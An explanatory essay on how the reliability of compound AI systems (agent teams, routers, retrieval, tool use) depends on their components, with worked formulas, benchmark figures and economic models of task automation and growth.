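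They consider the most reliable finding to be that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. This is at most a tendency. Single agents scored 34.4 percent on command-line tasks, below that threshold, yet centralised teams did 19 percent worse. The term for this effect was also no longer significant in the strictest statistical check.

In a small additional test, 13 teams that mixed strong and weak models searched for answers in BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger member.

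### Choosing a model for each question

Routing avoids discussion altogether. Suppose one model solves 90 percent of coding questions and 60 percent of mathematics questions, another does the reverse, and both kinds are equally common. Each model alone scores 75 percent. If a router sends a share $r$ of questions to the right specialist, the system scores

$$0.6 + 0.3\,r,$$

which beats either model as soon as the router is right more than half the time, and reaches 90 percent if it is always right. If one model is better at both subjects, routing by subject cannot beat it.

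Sakana AI has built several systems that combine different models. In one of them, *Trinity*, a small trained coordinator directed models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. On four benchmarks it was not trained on, Trinity had a higher average score than any of the models it could call.

A later product, Fugu, comes in two versions. The faster one sends each request to a single model, and Fugu Ultra plans work for several. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains how the router learns. The developers run every available model several times on each training question and calculate its average score $\bar r_j$. The router then learns to choose model $j$ with probability

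$$p(j) = \frac{e^{\bar r_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar r_k/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly it prefers the better model. With $\tau = 0.1$, it should choose a model that scores 0.90 over one that scores 0.60 about 95 percent of the time, but over one that scores 0.85 only 62 percent of the time. It loses little when it confuses two models that are nearly equal. A second stage of training uses whole coding sessions, because some models plan well but handle tools badly.

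The strongest evidence that a team of different models can beat its best member comes from Sakana AI, which reports that Fugu does better than any model it calls on a range of difficult benchmarks. The release announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, reports that Fugu Ultra matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which it could call. But the company took the other models' scores from their developers, so differences in test conditions may account for some of Fugu's lead. The comparison also doesn't show how well the best model would do with as much computation as Fugu Ultra.

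Models can also build on each other's attempts. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a system that searches for programs to solve 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were then very hard for AI models. Each puzzle includes worked examples, so the system can score a program by how many examples it reproduces. After each attempt, the system decides whether to improve an old program or start a new one, and which model to use.

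With up to 250 attempts per puzzle, OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct program for 27.5 percent of the puzzles. A team of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 found one for just over 30 percent, a difference of only a few puzzles. The team solved at least one puzzle that no member could solve alone. o4-mini wrote the first program for it, which was wrong, and the other two models used that program as a hint and corrected it. This is amplification, which can let a team do better than it could by picking the best of its members' separate answers. When the system had to choose two final answers per puzzle, its score dropped to 19.2 percent, so it often failed to choose a correct answer it had found.

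Another arrangement puts a cheap model in charge and lets it consult stronger ones. In the closest test, from Kim and colleagues' mixed-team experiments, a weak Claude model directing strong ones scored 42 percent, while a team of only strong Claude models scored 32 percent. With OpenAI and Google models, the same arrangement did worse than the all-strong team. In all three families, however, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents beat a strong orchestrator with weak sub-agents, so a developer who can afford strong models in only one role might start by using them as sub-agents. On other tasks, the planner-executor experiments sometimes favoured the opposite choice.

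### More attempts from the best model

A mixed team usually makes more attempts than a single model, which may explain some of its advantage. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several open models answer a request and then had models write new answers based on all of those answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with a reference, the mixture scored 65.1 percent and GPT-4o scored 57.5 percent.

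Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested where such gains come from. The best of six models scored 53.1 percent alone, and a mixture of all six scored 59.1, which counts as strong synergy. But when the best model wrote all six answers and the same aggregator combined them, the score was 65.7. Adding weaker models lowered the quality of the answers, and the extra variety did not make up for it.

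They repeated the test with three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics, with the general model as aggregator:

| Test | Best member, one answer | Best of 13 mixtures | Six answers from the best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Code | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

In mathematics, even combining six answers from the specialist gave a worse result than using one, because a model weaker at mathematics combined them. When the specialist also combined the answers, the score was 69.8 percent. Like any selector, the aggregator is in series with the models that propose answers.

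This result is consistent with the case for routing, because taking six answers from the best member requires knowing which model is best at the task, which a router has to learn. When Li and colleagues mixed the three subjects into one test, two mixtures came out slightly ahead, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. All the models were from 2024, and stronger models with less uneven quality might gain more from mixing.

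### What separates gain from loss

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, gives a way to calculate whether choosing among answers will pay. Start from a default answer, such as the best member's. Let $g$ be the share of questions where the default is wrong but another answer is right, and $q$ the share of those that the system corrects. Let $b$ be the share where the default is right, and $h$ the share of those that the system spoils. If the selector can judge every question, then

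$$\text{gain} = g\,q - b\,h.$$

In the GPQA Diamond results from Pappu and colleagues, $b$ is 78 percent and $g$ is 10.8 percent. A team that talks its best member out of one in ten right answers loses 7.8 points, so it must correct 72 percent of the recoverable questions to match that member. On Humanity's Last Exam, a team that does the same loses 2.9 points and needs to correct only 16 percent. Strong synergy is therefore harder to reach when the best member is good, which may partly explain why extra agents help less above a certain level.

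Teams have a larger $g$ when their members make different errors. Hu took five answers per question from a single model on GPQA Diamond. All five were the same for 87.5 percent of questions, and $g$ was only 3.0 percent. Pappu's four different models had a $g$ more than three times as high, although lucky guesses by the weaker models probably account for some of the difference.

Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed even more often.

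Voting is especially harmed when models give the same wrong answer. If only one of three models is right, the other two outvote it whenever they make the same mistake, which here would happen nearly twice as often as if their errors were random. On the five tests from Pappu and colleagues, a majority vote without discussion scored 3.5 to 15 points below the best single model.

A good way to recognise the right answer raises $q$ and keeps $h$ low. On 2,888 runs of programming problems, Hu compared several ways to choose among five programs from one model, using its first program as the default:

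| Selector | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests supplied with the problem | 235 | 0 | 8.1 |
| A model from the same family | 199 | 98 | 3.5 |
| Tests written by a model | 80 | 2 | 2.7 |
| A smaller model from another family | 175 | 118 | 2.0 |
| Perfect choice | 339 | 0 | 11.7 |

The two models used as selectors corrected many errors, but they also rejected right answers, which erased at least half of the gain. A model used as a judge can also miss errors that it shares with the models it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because they accept wrong answers that match their own.

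Finally, the team must use the information it has. A router or a test suite has no answer of its own, so its choice takes full effect. Models in a discussion have to give up their own answers, and the ranking experiments show that they may only compromise with the expert. But if they deferred completely, the team would lose its protection against a saboteur and depend entirely on whoever names the expert.

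## Which tool-using systems depend on their weakest part, and which do not?

So far, whether a strong component can make up for a weak one has depended on details, such as whether a planner sees the results of its plan or whether two models make the same mistakes. These details can differ between two failures in the same system. For example, a coding agent recovers easily when a program fails its tests, but usually not when the tests omit something the user wanted. Most systems can fail in several ways, so the composition rule has to be identified separately for each kind of failure.

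### Five questions about a failure

Five questions usually decide which rule a failure follows:

1. Must every part succeed? If two of three voters are enough, one wrong voter does no damage.
2. Can the system see the failure? A crash is visible, but a wrong and plausible number is not.
3. Can the system repeat the step cheaply? It can run a search again in seconds, but a sent email stays sent.
4. Do the parts fail for different reasons? A second attempt or a backup helps only if it can succeed where the first attempt failed.
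5. Can the work go round the weak part? A model that cannot open a database may find the same figure in a report.

In the error-repair formula $e\,(1 - d\,r)$, $e$ is the part's failure rate. Question 2 determines $d$, the share of failures detected, and questions 3 to 5 determine $r$, the share of detected failures that are repaired. Suppose the research assistant's search fails on 40 percent of questions. If the assistant notices every failure and another search method then succeeds 60 percent of the time, 16 percent of questions remain without documents. If it notices only half of the failures, 28 percent remain. If it notices all of them but the other method uses the same index and succeeds only 10 percent of the time, 36 percent remain. One bad answer can therefore be enough to prevent recovery.

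### Two failures in each of seven systems

For each system, the table applies the questions to one failure the system can often absorb and one it usually cannot. "O-ring" marks a part that is in series with the rest. If the same hard cases make several parts fail at once, the weakest-link rule fits better.

| System and failure | Must every part succeed? | Visible? | Cheap to repeat? | Different reasons? | Way round? | Rule |
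|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runner: the code crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Often | Substitution |
| Code runner: the model sets up the wrong calculation | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely | No | O-ring |
| Retrieval: search finds nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, memory | Substitution |
| Retrieval: search finds a misleading page | No | Rarely | Yes | Partly | Only if the model ignores the page | Harm |
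| Coding agent: a program fails a test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Substitution |
| Coding agent: the tests omit a requirement | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely | No | O-ring |
| Proof agent: a step is invalid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, another proof | Substitution |
| Proof agent: the formal statement is wrong | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely | No | O-ring |
| Office agent: a login fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Often | Substitution |
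| Office agent: a payment goes to the wrong firm | Yes | Late | No | – | No | O-ring |
| Scientific models: one specialist predicts badly | Not always | After a measurement | No | Partly | Yes, another method | Partial substitution |
| Scientific models: the generalist asks the wrong question | Yes | Rarely | No | Rarely | No | O-ring |
| Agent team: one member is wrong | No | With a good selector | Yes | Partly | Yes | Substitution |
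| Agent team: members share an error | No | No | Yes | No | No | Common-cause failure |

A calculator replaces the ability to do exact arithmetic, and a code runner also replaces the ability to carry out long procedures, but the model still has to set up the calculation and use its result. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, a calculator for word problems with large numbers. It used the calculator on 97 percent of the problems and solved 2 percent. When they allowed calls on only 20 percent of the problems, it solved 14 percent. The calculator made no mistakes, so the model must have failed the other problems by calling it badly or misusing its output.

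A coding agent that can run tests needs much less ability to judge whether a program is correct. If retries take little compute, it also needs somewhat less skill at writing programs, which is how a small model with eight attempts could match a much larger one. A proof checker does the same for mathematics, almost without error. In both cases someone still has to state the problem correctly, because the checks will not catch a mistake in the problem statement.

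An office agent's tools let it use mail, accounts and shops, but the agent still has to judge whom to pay and what to send. If it gets each of 20 irreversible actions right 99 percent of the time, it has an 82 percent chance of getting all 20 right, however good its other tools are. Its developer can change the answer to question 3 by having the agent prepare drafts and ask for approval before it sends or buys anything.

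The closest experimental evidence for office agents comes from simulated customer service. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distracting text to tasks in which a model uses tools to serve shop and airline customers. On the shop tasks, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.8 to 40.0 when its input included an unrelated chat, and to 25.2 when it included misleading text written to resemble the task. On the airline tasks, it fell from 52.0 to 40.0 and 44.0 respectively. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) found that web agents' success rate fell from 40–50 percent to below 10 percent in the worst case when the record of earlier steps contained added noise. Most of these agents ran out of steps, often because they were stuck in a loop. A real inbox also contains much irrelevant text, so an agent's ability to ignore it may matter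 more than the quality of any tool.

When a generalist model directs specialist scientific models, it can leave a prediction, such as a property of a molecule, to a specialist. The generalist still has to choose a useful question and recognise when a case lies outside what the specialist can predict. A laboratory measurement can expose a bad prediction, as CALIPER did when it tested a language model's advice, but measurements are slow and expensive to repeat. This classification is deduced from how such systems work, not from experiments.

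In a team of agents, one member can supply knowledge that another lacks, but this helps only if the team adopts the right member's answer. Teams often failed to do this by discussion and did better when they used tests or routers.

### When a source does harm

Retrieval-augmented generation searches for documents to supply facts that the model didn't retain from training. If the search finds nothing, the model can still answer from what it did retain, or decline to answer. A poor document can be worse than none, because it may lead the model to a wrong answer it would otherwise have avoided.

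*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates failures of search from failures of reading. Documents are sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite answer. For example, a page that only explains the "Page Not Found" error is relevant but insufficient if the question is which laboratory's room 404 gave the error its name. Experts judged whether the documents were sufficient for each of 115 questions, and the researchers recorded whether each model answered correctly, withheld an answer or answered wrongly. The table gives percentages in that order.

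| Model | Sufficient documents | Insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 / 2 / 14 | 10 / 50 / 40 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 5 / 13 | 23 / 62 / 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 / 11 / 3 | 10 / 54 / 37 |
| Gemma 27B | 71 / 3 / 25 | 10 / 56 / 35 |

Even with a perfect search component, these 2024 models would answer 3 to 25 percent of questions wrongly. When the documents were insufficient, three of the four models answered wrongly more than a third of the time, although they could have withheld an answer.

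The clearest sign of harm comes from larger tests in the same project. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1 percent wrongly with insufficient ones. The first figure probably covers a whole dataset and the second only the questions with insufficient documents, which may be harder, but that difference cannot explain the whole increase. In the three datasets, about 23 to 56 percent of questions had insufficient documents. Even if all of Gemma's errors without documents fell on those questions, its error rate on them would be at most 45 percent (10.2 / 0.226).

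Retrieval can lower a model's rate of wrong answers. With retrieval, a small Mistral model's rate fell from 63.6 to 59.4 percent of questions in one dataset and from 60.4 to 44.2 percent in another. Mistral guessed even when it had no information, so a poor document could do little to make it less cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious without documents, withholding an answer on 84.1 percent of questions, but it withheld an answer on only 52 percent with them.

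Newer experiments show that documents can also lead a model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, asked GPT-4o 100 questions about common misconceptions, and it answered 74 correctly from memory. With three Wikipedia passages per question, it got 28 of those 74 wrong, and with three false passages it got 42 of them wrong. The Wikipedia passages must have lowered its overall accuracy, because even if they had corrected all 26 of its original errors, it would have scored only 72. An automatic search chose the passages, and some may not have contained the answer.

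In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on medical questions. One experiment used 100 questions for which every search method had found enough evidence. Llama 3.1-70B answered 41 percent correctly without documents and 66 percent with documents from keyword search. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, its accuracy fell to 26 percent, even though the evidence for every question was still there. All five models scored lower with the unrelated documents mixed in than with no documents at all.

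Neither the minimum nor the average can produce this result, because neither can fall below both components. Both rules also treat the model's quality as fixed, whereas the documents change it. A better description uses three accuracies for the same model: $a_0$ without documents, $a_+$ with clean results and $a_-$ with noisy ones. If a share $s$ of searches returns clean results, the system's accuracy is $s\,a_+ + (1-s)\,a_-$. When clean results help and noisy ones hurt, search is worth using only if

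$$s > \frac{a_0 - a_-}{a_+ - a_-}.$$

For Llama 3.1-70B, this gives (0.41 − 0.26) / (0.66 − 0.26), or about 38 percent. Qwen2.5-72B scored 38 percent without documents and 35 percent with clean ones from keyword search, so no improvement in that search would have made retrieval useful for this model. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about five points, so these thresholds are rough.

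How much a model already knows affects how much irrelevant documents reduce its accuracy. *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that a search had returned. Accuracy held up on a task that the underlying model already did well but fell sharply on two others.

Search can also make a model try to answer questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. On these averages, search would reduce the number of correct responses only if more than about two thirds of the questions were unanswerable. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for more than half of the fall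 in correct refusals, and the average fall among the other eight was only 2.5 points.

Checking the search results before answering can make some of these silent failures visible. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one component compares the search results with the question and lists what is missing. The system then searches for those facts. It answered 90.1 percent of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four document collections. However, Google tested its own product, used a language model to judge the answers, and reported no error rate for the check itself.

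### Tool-calling skill as a component

To benefit from a tool, a model has to recognise that it needs the tool, write a valid request and use the reply. These skills are in series with the tool, and improving the tool doesn't supply them. Wu and colleagues separately measured the decision to call a tool. They asked models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects from real chats, without web search, with compulsory search and with the choice left to the model. They also calculated the score a model would get if it searched only when searching improved the answer. The last two columns below are calculated from these scores, which run from 0 to 100.

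| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides | Perfect choice | Gain where search helps | Loss where it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 58 | 70 | 70 | 83 | 25 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 76 | 72 | 81 | 20 | 5 |
| Mistral 3.1-24B | 70 | 83 | 70 | 88 | 18 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 86 | 85 | 94 | 9 | 8 |

Compulsory search raises GPT-5.5's score by only one point because it adds nine points on some questions and removes eight on others. As models learn more, search has fewer gaps in their knowledge to fill, and choosing when to use it becomes relatively more important. The perfect-choice score overstates what a real system could reach because it takes the better of two answers after the fact. GPT-5.5's answers vary randomly between runs, so some of the nine points are due to chance.

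Models sometimes fail to call tools they need and sometimes call tools they don't need. Mistral never searched when it had the choice, and so scored 13 points lower than when it had to search. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), Llama 3.2-3B failed to call a tool it needed on 39.0 percent of arithmetic questions, while Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2 percent. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B's more common error was failing to call a tool it needed. When *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) offered leading models only irrelevant tools, they still called one 19.8 percent of the time.

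A model can decide to call a tool and still fail to write a valid call. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent when it had to reason before acting. It described its plan to call a tool but never produced a valid call. The tools and the model's knowledge had not changed, so testing either would have missed the problem. CrossEval's results are consistent with this, since the Llama models' scores on combined tasks stayed close to their tool-use scores.

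Developers can take part of the decision to call a tool away from the model. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on models' internal states to predict when a model needed help. With the classifier, GPT-OSS-120B scored 76 instead of 72. This was only the same as its score with compulsory search, but it took 28 percent fewer calls. Predicting whether a call would help was much harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns.

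### Failures in production

Experiments test the failures researchers think of, so reports from real systems are a useful check. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sorts 150 incidents by where they began: 38 in search, 31 in text generation, 29 in tools, 28 in the software that coordinates the parts and 24 in the connections between them. In 51 percent of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing all its health checks. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

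In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new model but left the old model to encode the queries. Both models worked, but their vectors no longer matched, so the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. In another incident, a tool returned a malformed reply and the system retried all weekend, which cost $2,400. Retrying could not help because the failure had the same cause every time.

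Paul and Nandy's figures should be treated with caution because 97 of the 150 "production" incidents come from the post-mortems and issue trackers of open-source projects. They also included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, so their collection cannot show whether failures between parts are more common than failures within them. One of their main examples cannot have happened as described. They report that a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs and then failed an equality check, but computers store both as the same number in the usual 64-bit format.

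Two other collections support the view that many failures occur outside the language model. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah et al., 2026) attributes 62 faults to tools and integration, often where an agent's request did not match what an outside system required. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares 1,196 failure records from GitHub with 397 from academic papers. The GitHub records mostly concerned execution, tools and infrastructure, while the papers emphasised planning and reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that each source is biased. Users report what they can see, such as a crash, so issue trackers such as GitHub's probably undercount reasoning errors that cause no visible failure.

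Some production systems can also work around a weak part. In *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems*, Prasad (2026) reports that when a database tool fails, Salesforce's agents receive an error message and can then reason from text instead. Salesforce reports that its agents stayed available more than 95 percent of the time during partial outages. However, availability measures whether an agent replies, not whether the reply is correct. If an agent guesses a figure it could not look up, the workaround hides a failure that would otherwise have been visible.

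### The case for one general rule

Most of these systems are a series of partly redundant groups. Several attempts, sources or models can share one job, but the jobs themselves must all succeed. When failures are rare and independent, reliability engineers can write the failure rate of such a system as a sum:

$$1 - C \approx \sum_{k} \prod_{i \in k} f_i.$$

Each $k$ is a minimal set of parts whose joint failure spoils the result, and $f_i$ is the failure rate of part $i$. A part with no backup is its own set. Suppose a model makes a bad tool call 2 percent of the time and misreads the result 3 percent of the time, and each of two search methods fails 10 percent of the time. The total is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 6 percent. The search methods fail most often, but halving the failures of one of them lowers the total by only half a percentage point, while halving the misreadings lowers it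 by one and a half points.

A defender of the O-ring rule could answer that this is still multiplication. If we treat each redundant group as one block, the system's success rate is the product of the blocks' success rates. Dependence between blocks is no obstacle either, because probability theory always allows

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2)\cdots$$

where $A_i$ means that block $i$ succeeds. That is correct, but it is an identity and not a forecast. The O-ring rule makes a prediction only if improving one component leaves the other factors unchanged. In BrowseComp-Plus it did not, since better search raised GPT-5's accuracy by a much smaller factor than GPT-4.1's.

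A forecaster rarely knows the failure rates and could fit a single curve instead. For small changes, a formula such as $C = k\,s^{\alpha} a^{\beta}$ approximates almost any smooth rule if the exponents come from data, so it can be good enough to predict the effect of the next small upgrade. But the exponents describe the current design. When the research assistant gained a second search component, each component became much less important than the first had been alone, and no curve fitted to the old design would have predicted that.

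Harmful sources are also a problem for the series-of-groups account, because a block diagram assumes that a failed part contributes nothing, whereas a misleading document makes the part that reads it perform worse. A developer has to test the source and its reader together, with good and bad documents, before including them in the diagram.

A single rule can fairly summarize a whole system when one kind of failure causes most of its losses. In the tests of Llama 3.2-3B with a calculator, the model misused the tool so often that hardly anything else affected the score. A stronger model that used the calculator properly would lose most of its marks elsewhere, and the system with that model could then follow a different rule.

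## What happens to the whole when the parts improve at different speeds?

Small differences in growth compound, so the composition rule matters even more for a forecast than for a single measurement. Suppose two components start with a quality of 1, and one improves by 50 percent a year and the other by 10 percent. After five years they stand at 7.59 and 1.61. This example assumes for now that quality has no upper limit, as with speed or task length.

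| Composition rule | Elasticity of substitution | Whole after 5 years | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 6 | Growth in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (weakest-link rule) | 0 | 1.61 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 2.66 | 27% | 15% | 11% |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 3.50 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Average | infinite | 4.60 | 30% | 43% | 48% |
| Best member | – | 7.59 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

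The product is higher than any of these. It reaches 12.23 and grows by 65 percent every year, because 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65.

To see why the rules drift apart, call the fast component $s$ and the slow one $a$. Under the CES function with exponent $p$, the growth rate of the whole at any moment is a weighted average of the two growth rates:

$$g_C = w\,g_s + (1-w)\,g_a, \qquad w = \frac{s^{\,p}}{s^{\,p} + a^{\,p}}.$$

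When the elasticity is below one, $p$ is negative, and the weight on the fast component shrinks as that component pulls ahead. For the harmonic mean, this weight falls from 50 percent to 17 percent after five years and 4 percent after ten, so the growth rate of the whole approaches the slow component's rate. When the elasticity is above one, the weight on the fast component rises towards 100 percent, and the growth rate of the whole approaches the fast component's rate. When the elasticity is exactly one, the weights stay constant.

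An elasticity $\sigma$ below one also limits how much the fast component can contribute. However good the fast component gets, the whole stays below $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times the slow one. That limit is twice the slow component at an elasticity of 0.5, and 1.35 times at 0.3.

### When quality cannot exceed 1

A success rate of 0.9 cannot grow by 50 percent, so for success rates it makes more sense to track how fast failures fall. Suppose the research assistant's search component, which starts at 0.6, halves its failures every year, while the analysis model, which starts at 0.9, cuts its failures by 10 percent a year. If failures are independent, the failure rates are:

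| Year | Search | Analysis | Both must work | Either one suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 46% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 8.1% | 17.3% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.001% |

Search is the weaker component for a little over two years. After ten years, nearly all failures come from the analysis model, which started out as the better component. If both components must work, the overall failure rate eventually falls by only 10 percent a year, so the O-ring rule behaves like a weakest link in the long run. If either one is enough, the overall failure rate is the product of the two components' failure rates, and it falls by 55 percent a year, faster than either of them.

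Time horizons give the same result in another form. If each component has a constant chance of failing per minute, and both work throughout the task, the two chances add up. The half-lives then combine as

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{T_s} + \frac{1}{T_a},$$

which is half the harmonic mean. Two components with half-lives of one hour give a system with a half-life of 30 minutes. If the components' half-lives grow by 50 and 10 percent a year, the system's half-life is 80 minutes after five years, 2.66 times as long as at the start. The O-ring rule for success rates is therefore an elasticity of one half for horizons, at least if the hazard really is constant.

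### Freed time goes to the remaining tasks

Economists have studied the same problem in jobs where AI takes over some of the tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job's output as the product of the qualities of its tasks, with a worker dividing a fixed amount of time among them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

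For example, suppose a job has four tasks, the worker has four hours, and each hour spent on a task halves the chance of failing at it. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.9.

| Tasks automated | Hours per remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Whole job | Gain from the last machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.063 | – |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.60 | 0.197 | 0.135 |
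| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.456 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.683 | 0.228 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.656 | −0.027 |

The second machine adds almost twice as much as the first. If each machine costs the equivalent of 0.15 finished jobs, buying one loses money, but buying both is profitable. Gans and Goldfarb show more generally that firms may adopt automation in bundles, even when the machines improve smoothly.

The machine starts out better than the worker at every task, but the worker should keep the last one because, with four hours to spend on it, the worker reaches 0.94. Partial automation can raise the value of labour in this way, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which average how exposed each task is to AI will overstate job losses when tasks are complements. Radiologists may be an example. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are more of them, with higher pay,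 than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised against training any more.

The effect can also end abruptly. In the example, a machine with a quality of 0.95 would also take over the last task. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, and that employment also depends on whether better and cheaper work attracts enough new customers.

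### Why AI may do a step that people do better

The order of the steps matters too. In Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a firm can let AI carry out several consecutive steps while a person checks only the final output. If the output is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. When one check takes time $t$ and the steps succeed with probabilities $q_i$, the expected human time is

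$$\frac{t}{\prod_i q_i}.$$

Their example has three steps, with times that could be in minutes:

| Step | Person does it | Prompting and checking one AI attempt | AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two should go to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Giving all three to AI takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI does the second step even though its repeated attempts take 11.7 minutes and a person would need only about half as long. Giving that step to a person would break the chain of AI steps, and someone would again have to spend 25 minutes on the first step.

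This depends heavily on a perfect final check. The chain succeeds on only 26 percent of attempts, so the reviewer sees mostly wrong results. If the reviewer missed a tenth of them, 22 percent of the accepted results would be wrong. With the steps separate, the same miss rate would make only about 1 percent of the results accepted from the third step wrong.

Chains also make the returns to better AI uneven. In a second example, Demirer and colleagues take the last two steps and let AI quality $\alpha$ rise from 0 to 1. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability $\alpha$ and at the hard one with probability $\alpha^{11}$. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and the time falls to 10.3 minutes, with each improvement saving less than the one before. Above about 0.92, AI does both steps, and the time drops to 4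 minutes as quality approaches 1. When AI takes over the hard step, the saving from one more hundredth of quality jumps from about 0.05 to 1.35 minutes. Better AI never makes the work slower in this model, but the return to further improvement falls before it rises.

Demirer and colleagues find some evidence of chains in data on US occupations. After they control for the type of work, AI is about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to carry out a task when it also carries out the one next to it. But the average chain is only 1.45 tasks long, and they had to use a language model to order the tasks because the data do not record the order. Their economic model also predicts that firms will use less AI where the suitable steps are scattered. That held for business processes whose order practitioners had documented, but the occupational data showed no clear effect. These are all associations,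 so they do not prove that chaining is the cause.

### Weak links and economic growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the CES function to a whole economy. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, the elasticity is only 0.3, which makes the remaining human tasks weak links. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $\theta$ of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

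$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\theta}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by 0.9 percent at 0.3. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3.

These figures are low partly because they assume that nothing else changes, which leaves the freed workers and machines idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already doing them, the exponent would become $1/(1-\sigma)$, and the gain would be 2.9 percent for software and 78 percent for cognitive work. Many programmers would not be good electricians, so the actual gains probably fall between these and the earlier figures.

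Jones and Tonetti's full model does move workers, and it lets automation spread. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run it with two sets of assumptions:

| | Like the US private business sector | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
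| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Explosive growth | no | around 2060 |

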